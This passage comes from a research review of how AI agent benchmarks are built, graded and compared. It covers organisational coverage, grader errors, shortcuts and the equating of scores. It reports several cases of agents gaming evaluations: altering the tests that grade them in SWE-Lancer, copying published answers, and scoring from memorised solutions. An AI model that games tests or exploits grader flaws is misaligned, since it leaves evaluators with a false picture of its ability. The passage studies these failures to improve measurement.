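They also estimated complexity by counting the distinct steps in agents' attempts. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. The count leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and whether conditions change during the work, because task descriptions rarely contain enough information to judge either.

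### Organisational conditions

The audit by Barres and colleagues focuses on these missing conditions. They divide the structure of organisational work into six dimensions and check which ones each benchmark includes. Their main sample is 522 prominent benchmarks from two industry indices, papers singled out by leading conferences, and the model reports of five AI companies. For comparison, they examined 523 conference benchmarks that a language model had classified as organisational or game-based from their titles and abstracts. The two samples share 48 benchmarks.

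The table gives the number of benchmarks in each sample whose developers claim to include each dimension.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Prominent (522) | Organisational or game-based (523) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other people's activities | 19 (4%) | 165 (32%) |
| Information structure | Who holds the relevant knowledge, and whether sources agree | 66 (13%) | 272 (52%) |
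| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or override | 27 (5%) | 86 (16%) |
| Temporal structure | Deadlines, waiting and the required order of work | 34 (7%) | 176 (34%) |
| Incentive structure | Conflicting interests, rewards and penalties | 44 (8%) | 194 (37%) |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | 45 (9%) | 179 (34%) |
| At least one dimension | | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) |

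A paper can mention, claim or measure a dimension. It mentions a dimension if it discusses it anywhere, even as a limitation. It claims a dimension if it states that its own tasks, environment or grader include it, and it measures a dimension if it reports a separate result for it. For example, τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, claims authority structure because the agent must follow a rule about when to transfer a customer to a human. It measures interdependence because it compares agents working alone with agents that have to guide a simulated customer. GPT-4.1's success rate dropped by 18% when it had to guide the customer.

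Developers mention at least one dimension for 312 (60%) of the prominent benchmarks, claim one for 118 (23%), and measure one for 81 (16%). Many developers evidently know about these dimensions and leave them out. The difference between claiming and measuring a dimension affects how people can use the results. If an agent has to get approval for a purchase, but the benchmark reports only an overall success rate, a low score could mean that the agent ignored the approval requirement or that it ordered the wrong part.

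The claims also cover a narrow range of situations. All 27 prominent benchmarks with authority structure involve formal authority, most often a written policy that the agent must follow. None involves what economists call real authority, the influence of someone who lacks the formal right to decide but knows more than the person who has that right. A colleague holds the information the agent needs in only 4 of the 66 benchmarks with information structure. Only two of the 19 with task interdependence, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Lancer, make the agent depend on colleagues in an organisation.

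Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of how far AI can automate remote work, claims to cover any of the six dimensions. In both, the agent works alone with materials it receives at the start. Barres and colleagues do not consider the tasks unrealistic, since both benchmarks use real professional work. The tasks are technically difficult but organisationally easy. A benchmark can therefore cover many occupations, as GDPval does, without covering any organisational conditions.

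Newer benchmarks include these conditions more often. Developers claim at least one dimension in one of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023, and in 42 of the 129 (33%) published between January and October 2026. Part of the increase comes from a shift in the indices towards agent benchmarks. Many tests with organisational features have not become prominent, as the comparison sample shows. The 77% figure for that sample does not estimate how common such tests are, because Barres and colleagues chose benchmarks that looked organisational or resembled games.

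In 108 of the 165 benchmarks with task interdependence, the agent depends on other players or agents in a game. It depends on colleagues in only seven. Games often have conflicting interests and changing conditions, but only two of the 135 benchmarks based solely on games include an authority structure. Bargaining well in such a game is relevant to negotiating with a supplier, but the game may never require the agent to check whether it is allowed to sign the contract.

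A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced these counts by coding the benchmarks from their papers or, where there was no paper, from web pages and similar documents. It did not examine task files or grading code, so the counts would miss an approval rule that is in the tasks but not in the paper, and would include a feature that developers describe but implement badly. The model had to support every positive label with a quotation, and the researchers checked that the quotation was in the text. When they repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the claim labels agreed.

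That agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, and much of it may be due to chance. About 7.5% of the possible claims in the prominent sample are positive. If the 94% includes negative labels and the 40 benchmarks were typical, two coders assigning positive labels at random at that rate would agree about 86% of the time. The finding that most prominent benchmarks lack organisational conditions could hold despite many labelling errors, but the smaller counts, such as the four benchmarks in which colleagues hold information, are less reliable.

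Two of the four researchers also work for Mercor, a company that connects human experts with AI laboratories and runs the APEX benchmarks. Mercor has an interest in the result because it could profit from demand for new tests of organisational work. The researchers have published their definitions and prompts, so others can repeat the coding with another model or with people.

The two audits contain little direct discussion of responsibility that stays open after an agent delivers a result. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, distinguish this from work that ends on delivery. In AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone use, a messaging task is complete once the phone's database contains the right message. An employee who writes to a supplier may have to wait for the answer, correct a misunderstanding and reopen the matter when the price changes. Barres and colleagues' temporal structure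 includes deadlines and waiting times, but a benchmark can include both and still end with the first delivery.

### The order of actions

Coverage can also be narrow within a single kind of work. A customer-service agent acts through tools, such as one that looks up a reservation and another that cancels it. Benchmark developers usually write a story about a customer and then work out which tools the agent should use. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Matter of TASTE* that this produces an arbitrary selection of tool combinations. They define coverage by the sequences of tools that lead to correct solutions. Requests from two customers with different names and destinations therefore add little coverage if both require the same tools in the same order.

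Their method, TASTE, begins with the sequences and writes the stories afterwards:

- A statistical model proposes each tool on the basis of the two before it. A language model judges whether the resulting sequences are plausible, and the statistical model learns to prefer combinations that are common in plausible sequences and rare in implausible ones. In the airline domain, 86.7% of its sequences passed this check, compared with 6.7% when it chose tools at random.
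- A clustering program groups 2,000 candidate sequences by similarity and selects a typical one from each group. Replacing one flight search with another counts as a small difference, while replacing a search with a cancellation counts as a large one.
- Language models turn each selected sequence into a task with a customer and a database, check that an agent can solve it, and then make it harder.

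Keren and colleagues applied TASTE to the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench, keeping the number of tasks the same. The share of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%, and the average difference between sequences rose by up to 124%. Most scores fell. With one of the simulated customers, Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped from 72% to 34% on airline tasks and from 90% to 55% on telecom tasks.

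TASTE also deliberately made the tasks harder, so the fall in scores does not show how much the original benchmark's narrow coverage had inflated the models' earlier scores. It made customers vague or uncooperative and added misleading database entries, such as a full flight on the route the customer wanted. In a separate comparison, success rates were 36% to 55% lower on tasks that Gemini 3 had hardened in this way than on the basic versions. Isolating the effect of coverage would require comparing the original tasks with new sequences of similar difficulty.

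The method also broadens coverage only within the tools of three customer-service domains. Plausible sequences were selected using a language model rather than an airline's records, so a combination that occurs once a year could get as much weight as one that occurs every hour. This variety helps find weaknesses, but it does not show how often the agent would fail at an actual airline.

### The duties of public bodies

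Some organisations also have requirements that no list of tasks contains. A benefits office has to decide cases correctly, but also follow a lawful procedure and treat groups of applicants fairly. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria for benchmarks from research on public administration. Under these criteria, a benchmark should combine meaningful tasks into processes in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. The tasks should be realistic, specific to the public sector and representative of the whole process, and developers should report cost and fairness as well as success.

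The demand that benchmarks cover whole processes has a practical basis. Studies of failed government systems, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system for unemployment claims, often attribute the failures to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. Decisions that require discretion also take up only a small part of a public servant's time. A benchmark consisting only of such decisions could therefore misrepresent the job, even if each task were difficult and realistic.

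Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to assess about 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all their criteria. Developers reported cost in 20.7% of the papers that qualified as agent benchmarks, fairness in 1.9%, and both in just one paper. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security.

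The labels are more reliable for some criteria than for others. On a scale where 100% means perfect agreement, the model and the human experts reached only 29.2% on whether a benchmark was process-based. The model accepted 27.3% of the comparison papers on this criterion, and the experts accepted 8.8%. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this makes their negative finding safer, because a model that accepts more papers than the experts should miss few suitable benchmarks. But on public-sector relevance the model accepted fewer papers than the experts, 15.2% compared with 23.5%, so it could have missed some there. The finding is better supported by the fact that only one paper met both the cost and fairness criteria, which leaves almost no candidates whatever the other labels are.

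### Which work to sample

Wang and colleagues want developers either to cover work broadly or to concentrate on neglected fields that are highly digital and economically important, such as management and law. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, rejects choosing tasks by their share of the economy or by O*NET category. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), its analysts argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks already do not justify the price of a leading model. They therefore argue that anyone who wants to track the best models should test them where they will matter most.

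SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks provided by 14 specialised data suppliers. The tasks cover 11 domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI self-improvement, hardware design, materials science, AI alignment and software engineering. The firm deliberately left out government and real estate. The tasks are so hard that the best model scored only 12% when GDPx appeared in November 2026. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%. These low scores leave room to distinguish future models.

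The choice of tasks can change an agent's score considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of computing tasks and 50% of all others. It scores 70% on a suite in which half the tasks are about computing. Weighting the tasks by US employment, where computing and mathematics account for 7.6%, lowers its score to 53%. Both scores are correct averages for the mix of work they cover.

"Valuable" also leaves the choice open, because it has more than one meaning. Management's current payroll is more than twice that of computing, so a benchmark based on payroll would include many management tasks. GDPx has no separate management domain because SemiAnalysis looks for work in which a better model would make an unusually large difference. Unlike payroll, that criterion depends on a forecast about AI. The forecast may be right, but a high GDPx score would not confirm it.

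SemiAnalysis has the stronger case when the goal is to measure progress at the frontier, because thousands of routine tasks that every leading model passes would do little to show which model is better. Claims about whole organisations need to cover routine work too, since a chip company also has to pay its staff, rent its offices and answer its regulators. Leaving these tasks out would be harmless if cheaper models could already do them reliably, but GDPx contains no evidence that they can. Tasks with a low market price can still be difficult. Establishing service dates after a merger, for example, needs no frontier science but is organisationally difficult.

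Sampling in proportion to national employment would not solve this problem, because no organisation has the same mix of work as the country. A law firm and a hospital would each need different weights, preferably based on how their staff spend their time. If developers published separate results for each domain, a company could calculate its own average. Even Kan and colleagues offer two versions of their leaderboard and think there is a case for treating either as correct. One version leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes block the models, and gives partial credit in law and finance.

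However, reweighting results does not make up for missing tasks. Wang and colleagues' sample has no tasks from ten of the 23 job families, although some of these families probably consist mostly of physical work. If a company weighted GDPval's results by its own staffing figures, it would get a better average, but only for tasks that agents complete alone, without obtaining approvals or consulting colleagues.

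## Whether the scores measure the tasks

Any use of a benchmark's results, reweighted or not, assumes that each recorded pass and failure is correct. This is the scoring step in Kane's chain of inferences. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the assumption into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the developers want to test. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded.

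Task validity fails in the airline section of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something the rules don't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and it passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of these tasks without knowing any airline rules. It scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%.

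SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source programs, illustrates a failure of outcome validity. The agent reads a description of a fault and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch passes if the changed program passes tests that the agent has not seen, so a wrong patch can pass when the tests miss an important case.

The two conditions are hard to separate. A grader that also required the agent to explain its refusal would solve much of the τ-bench problem, and Zhu and colleagues list that problem under grading in their findings.

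The Agentic Benchmark Checklist combines two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, with standards for reporting results. Of the ten popular benchmarks it was applied to, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts include both small and large flaws. In WebArena, a benchmark of website use, the grading faults raised scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could alter the tests that graded it and score 100% without solving any tasks.

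### Errors that raise scores

Lenient graders and shortcuts both inflate scores. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors. Its lenient grader runs each program on random numbers but never varies the shape or memory layout of the data, so a program can pass even if it works for only one layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

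The main evidence on shortcuts is an audit by Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. They use the term "protocol validity" for the requirement that an agent cannot earn its score without the intended ability, given everything it can read, change or learn from feedback during the test. They examined 2,385 traces (records of what an agent did in a run) from 15 agent benchmarks. A language model checked each trace for whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. The audit also counted cases where a grader credited invalid work, even if the agent had attempted no trick, but not shortcuts that an agent found and did not use.

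In AutoLab, 24 of 36 traces (67%) met this standard. The shortcuts included published answers, information that should have been hidden, regularities in how the tasks were generated, and weaknesses in the grading. With so few traces, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 80%. In Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems, 331 of 494 successful runs (67%) met the standard. The rates for the other benchmarks ranged from zero to 22%. For five of them, the researchers had selected suspicious traces in advance, so those rates do not estimate how common shortcuts are. Five benchmarks had no traces that met the standard. Four of these were internal test suites, whose answers are presumably not online.

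When people labelled 53 of the Frontier Science traces by hand, they found that the model judging the traces had caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent copied its answer from a source, and had wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. Shao and colleagues report no comparable check for AutoLab.

The effect of a shortcut on scores could be measured in only five cases, where one score was available with the shortcut and another without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The largest difference came from a task in which an empty submission received full marks.

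Whether a shortcut makes a score misleading also depends on what the score is used to show. One AutoLab task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best design is public, and the agent submitted it and received full marks. An engineer with the same assignment should look up the design too. The score is misleading as evidence that the agent can discover algorithms, but it is reasonable evidence that the agent can find and use a known solution, which is a large part of ordinary office work.

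### Errors that lower scores

Graders also reject good work, and some tasks stop working. In OSWorld's section on using the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks broke because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points. That is the most the broken tasks could have lowered its score, since they make up 28% of the section.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for such errors in 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop work. Two language models judged every run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 of the 150 runs (10.7%), the agent had succeeded but the grader had rejected its work. In seven more (4.7%), the task was broken; one required the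 agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

Overall, 15.3% of the failures were scored wrongly, with a 95% interval from 10% to 22%. On the reviewed runs, the rate varied from 8% to 20% depending on which model or group judged them. Five of the 23 failures from WebArena's checks of answers and web pages were wrong, compared with none of the 24 from checks of business records in WorkArena, a benchmark of office workflows.

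If the overall rates held for an agent that scored 60%, removing the broken tasks and counting the wrongly rejected successes would raise its score to about 65%. Its true score could still be below 60%, because Dong and colleagues examined no passes and so could not find wrong ones. Shao and colleagues looked mainly for undeserved credit and found inflated scores. Neither audit measures a benchmark's net error.

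### Errors that change the order of models

A grader can make many mistakes and still rank agents correctly. Suppose it wrongly passes a share f of unsuccessful attempts and wrongly fails a share g of successful ones. An agent with a true success rate of p then receives an expected score of

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

If the grader passes 10% of every agent's failed attempts (f) and fails 10% of its successful ones (g), an agent with a true success rate of 60% scores 58%, and one with a true rate of 55% scores 54%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. If the weaker agent is better at finding shortcuts and its f alone rises to 30%, it scores 63% and overtakes the stronger one. The expected order therefore changes only if error rates differ between agents, for instance because one has seen the answers in training or writes in a format that the grader rejects.

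Scoring errors are more likely to change a leaderboard's rankings when agents' scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. Although this was only about 26 tasks, 24% of the top 50 positions on the leaderboard were wrong.

### Different graders for the same conversations

Benchmarks usually have a reference answer to compare results with. A company that has put an agent to work usually has none, so it may use a language model to judge the transcripts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 customer-service conversations from the airline and retail sections of τ²-bench. The benchmark's grader compared the final database and the agent's actions with the reference answer. The judge, a small model (gpt-4.1-mini), was given only the transcript and the record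 of tool calls.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. Im's counts imply that the same agents succeeded 53% of the time according to the benchmark's grader and 96% according to the judge. A company that compared a published benchmark score with its own judge's score could therefore mistake a difference between graders for better performance.

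To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague from the same organisation labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's output. In 11 of them, the agent had changed the database when the rules required it to refuse. The table compares four graders with these labels. The simple rule checks only whether the agent made a change and whether the task called for one. The error rates are for judgements of whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

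| Grader | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own grader | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 |
| Small model as judge | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 |
| Stronger model as judge (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 |
| Simple rule | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 |

Giving the small judge the airline's or shop's policy hardly helped. With the policy, the stronger judge caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The simple rule did well on forbidden changes because it used advance information about whether the task called for a change, but it would not detect that an agent had booked the wrong flight.

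The results were worst on policy compliance, which matters most for member competence. Labelling every conversation compliant would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, and the benchmark's grader, the small judge and the simple rule did no better. The two annotators agreed on this question only modestly more often than chance. The study covers two older agent models and one benchmark, so its error rates may not hold elsewhere. But if people cannot agree on whether an agent followed a written policy, a better judge model alone will not resolve the question.

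### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix flaws in SWE-bench, which contained vague descriptions and tests that rejected good patches. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented the result as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems, and AI companies soon began reporting scores on it as a standard figure for new models.

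OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly tests that demanded a particular implementation or checked for functions the description had left out. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name the agent could not have known from the description.

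These 82 or so faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so they could account for most of the remaining failures of a model that scores 80.9%. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of original solutions or task descriptions from memory. A faulty task could therefore lower a model's score unless the model had already seen the answer.

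OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark. The most common problem found was that tests were too lenient. For example, one task asked for a way to register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers counted 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the leading model solved every sound task, 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from broken ones, depending on which count is used. The Decoder's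 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### What repair leaves open

Developers can correct many of these faults. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist on CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One of the benchmark's checks had accepted a trace of an attempted attack as proof that the attack had worked. Correcting that check removed an overestimate of 32.5 points. Dong and colleagues recommend trying out a sample of tasks before release, and testing graders on both wrong answers and unusual correct ones. OpenAI adds that AI models now make it practical to inspect tasks and tests at a scale that used to cost too much.

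However, two rounds of selection did not produce a lasting coding benchmark, and the first round alone took about 5,000 individual reviews. Repairs also become outdated as websites change, answers enter training data and stronger agents find new shortcuts. Shao and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their audits whenever the tasks, agents, scaffolds or graders change. Benchmarks need this maintenance, but a well-maintained one can support sound claims about its own tasks.

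Developers often don't examine whether those tasks also represent the ability in the benchmark's name. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted as evidence even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes the research habits behind today's agent benchmarks better than the benchmarks themselves.

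Benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", may also differ less in what they measure than the labels suggest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings were often no more similar between benchmarks of the same capability than between benchmarks of different capabilities. One reason could be that models good at one kind of problem tend to be good at the others. All the tests were single exchanges without tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

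There is more direct evidence for coding agents. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by how widely the reference solution spreads through a program, how much code it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed in at least two of these ways, even when both were meant to test the same kind of work. Three benchmarks for adding features set up the work differently. FEA-Bench gives the agent the names and inputs of the functions it must write. FeatBench gives no such hints and includes only changes to existing functions. FeatureBench deletes working code, and the agent must restore the missing feature.

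Even if all three benchmarks had perfect graders, a software team might learn little from them about how well an agent would handle the team's own requests. Maintainers may also reject a patch that passes the tests if it changes too much code, duplicates a colleague's work or adds a feature that nobody wants to support.

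## Comparing scores from suites with different tasks

An agent that scores 70% on each of two suites may have done much better work on one than on the other. A percentage depends on which tasks the developers chose, how they weighted them, what counted as a pass, which scaffold the agent ran in and what budget it had. Perfect graders would not remove these differences. Readers often overlook them when they compare figures from several benchmarks to judge which model is best.

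### Difficulty, pass rules and scaffolds

An agent's score depends more on the benchmark than on the model. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from three companies on 54 benchmarks and found that differences between benchmarks accounted for about 75% of the variance in scores.

A suite's difficulty depends partly on which tasks its developers choose. Shi and colleagues also assembled Harbor-Index, a set of 82 tasks from 29 existing benchmarks. They started with 6,627 tasks, kept those on which three leading models had succeeded in at most 33% of trials, and then removed or repaired faulty ones. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had the best result, 28.0%. Because the tasks were selected to be hard, this score isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 is a worse agent than one that scores 60% on an easier suite.

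Selecting tasks this way can also favour models that were not used in the filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three models in the filter and was later evaluated on the finished test. The filter had removed many tasks that Gemini could solve, but none just because an outside model could solve them, so an outside model of equal ability would probably score higher than Gemini. Artificial Analysis warns of a similar bias in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions that its creators selected using particular models.

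The scoring rule can change a score even when the agent's work stays the same. AutomationBench-AA, based on a benchmark by the software company Zapier, contains 657 office workflows in simulated business applications. Each has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions the agent must not break. Artificial Analysis reports two results for GPT-6 Astra. It scores 68.5% when it gets partial credit for objectives and zero for any task with a broken guardrail, but it completes only 41.6% of the workflows in full. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that needs finished workflows.

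Scaffolds can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scores 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in a computer terminal, in one index and 56% in another that tests it inside Codex. With so few tasks, that difference could be chance. Some scores also come from more than one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some requests for safety reasons, and evaluators can either pass these to an older model or count them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis passed them to the older model, which was used on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

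### Weights

Two suites that contain the same tasks can rank the same models differently if they weight those tasks differently. Suppose model X scores 90 on coding and 50 on office work, while model Y scores 70 and 75. Model Y leads by 72.5 to 70 if coding and office work count equally, but model X leads by 82 to 71 if coding counts for 80% of the total.

| Weight of coding and office work | Model X | Model Y |
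|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 78 | 71.5 |
| 50% and 50% | 70 | 72.5 |
| 30% and 70% | 62 | 73.5 |

X leads whenever coding makes up more than five ninths (about 56%) of the total. But if one model is better on every part of a suite, it leads under any set of positive weights. A buyer who sees only the totals cannot tell whether one model is better on every part.

### Requirements for interchangeable scores

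Testing agencies face a similar problem when they use several forms of one examination, because some forms turn out slightly harder than others. Equating is a statistical adjustment that makes scores from different forms interchangeable. Paul Holland and Neil Dorans, in *Linking and Equating* (2006), give five requirements for it, and pairs of agent suites rarely meet them:

- Both tests must measure the same construct. A suite of software repairs and a suite of sales workflows do not. Even editions of one benchmark can differ. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security, while version 4.0 also includes science, hardware and media.
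- Both must be equally reliable. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks three times each and the 657 AutomationBench tasks once. If the tasks are independent, the 95% margin around Astra's Terminal-Bench score is 7 to 12 points either way, depending on how similar the three runs are. The margin around its share of completed workflows is about 4 points.
- The conversion must be symmetric, so that converting a score to the other test and back returns the original. Predictions fail this requirement. Suppose two suites both have an average of 50 and the same spread, with a correlation of 0.8. An agent with 70 on one has a predicted score of 66 on the other, but a score of 66 there predicts only 63 on the first suite.
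- The tests must be equitable, meaning that no test-taker has a reason to prefer one of them. The developer of model X would prefer the suite with more coding. A weak agent also has a better chance of a lucky result on a less precise test.
- The conversion must be the same for every group of test-takers. A conversion based on models from before a benchmark's answers appeared online could be wrong for later models that trained on them.

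Equating can therefore correct for small differences in difficulty between tests built to the same plan, but it cannot turn a coding score into an office-work score. Holland and Dorans distinguish equating from two weaker forms of linking. Prediction estimates a score on one test from a score on another. Scale alignment makes scores comparable in a looser sense, for example by matching scores that the same percentage of test-takers reach. American colleges use a table of scores matched this way to compare applicants' results on two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. An applicant would not necessarily have received the matching score on the other test.

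Matching percentiles is harder with agents because nobody has defined a population of models to calculate them from. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. Counting these as five models instead of one would change the percentiles.

### A common scale for school tests

In 1997 the US Congress asked whether a common scale could make state and commercial school tests comparable with one another and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of pupils' attainment. A National Research Council committee concluded in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that a single scale for all the tests was not feasible, because they differed in content, format, precision, purpose and consequences for pupils and schools. The committee accepted that linking two particular tests might work under limited conditions, but warned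 that the same differences would restrict what anyone could conclude from the link.

Agent suites differ in all these ways, and the consequences attached to scores may matter most. If a school's reputation depends on a state test, teachers prepare pupils for it, and scores can rise without an equal rise on NAEP. AI companies likewise have a reason to train models for the public benchmarks they advertise. If they do, a conversion from public-suite scores to private-suite scores would increasingly overestimate the private scores. Artificial Analysis has tried to limit this problem by basing more of its index on private questions or answers. That share doubled to 40% in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and then rose to 45%.

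Schools need links between tests because pupils cannot take every test, but a company can run an AI model on both suites if it can pay for the computing. Some researchers still estimate common scales from incomplete results, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or express scores as a time horizon. A company choosing between two available models needs fewer assumptions if it runs both on the same tasks.

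### The versions of one index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results from about ten tests. Its history during 2026 shows how much overall scores can change when the models stay the same. The table gives each model's score at its best setting.

| Index version | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.1, early June | 65 | – | – | – |
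| 4.1, mid-June | 60 | – | – | – |
| 4.1.1, 1 September | 62 | 66 | 61 | – |
| 4.3, September | 50 | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| 5, by November | – | 50 | – | 57 |

Fable 5 scored 64.9 points at its launch, as The Decoder reported, and 50 about three months later. The top score fell further, from 73 to 50, after the introduction of version 4.0 in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. The best models had not become less capable in either case.

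In the ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 1 September, Fable 5.1 scored 66, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each scored 61. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, so these scores do not compare Fable 5.1 with Astra. On version 4.2, from 4 September, Fable 5.1 was first and Astra second. By 9 September, version 4.3 had replaced version 4.2, and the two models were tied at 53.

On version 5, Fable scores 50 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.1*) and Astra scores 57 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). The Astra page does not name the version, but it lists version 5's tests. Between September and November, Fable's lead became a tie and then a seven-point lead for Astra.

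The tests behind the totals had changed considerably. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase, which consists of tasks from long business projects, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over professional documents. It removed a science test on which leading models had little left to gain. Version 4.3 replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0. These four tests make up 40% of version 4.3. Version 5 gives another 30% to two tests that 4.3 did not include, one on changes to open-source software and one on scientific work. It also drops GDPval-AA. The removal probably helped Astra, which had done worse on that test than its predecessor.

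Replacing a single benchmark can explain a large part of a drop in a suite's total score. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 52.0% on version 4.0. Terminal-Bench had a weight of 16% in the list that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, so the new version alone would lower Fable 5.1's total by 6.3 points. Smaller changes can also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed some of its graders and updated the banking test in August, most models moved by less than a point, but one gained 2.7 points.

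Artificial Analysis made these changes to bring the index closer to real work, prevent gaming and leave room for better models to score higher. These are good reasons, but any change of tasks also means that new totals can't be compared with earlier ones. If the index never changed, its totals would remain comparable, but it would gradually become less able to distinguish new models.

The tie at 53 also depends on the budget. At their highest settings, Fable 5.1 costs $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Astra scores 52 at its second-highest setting and Fable scores 47 at its lowest, each for about $2.35 per task.

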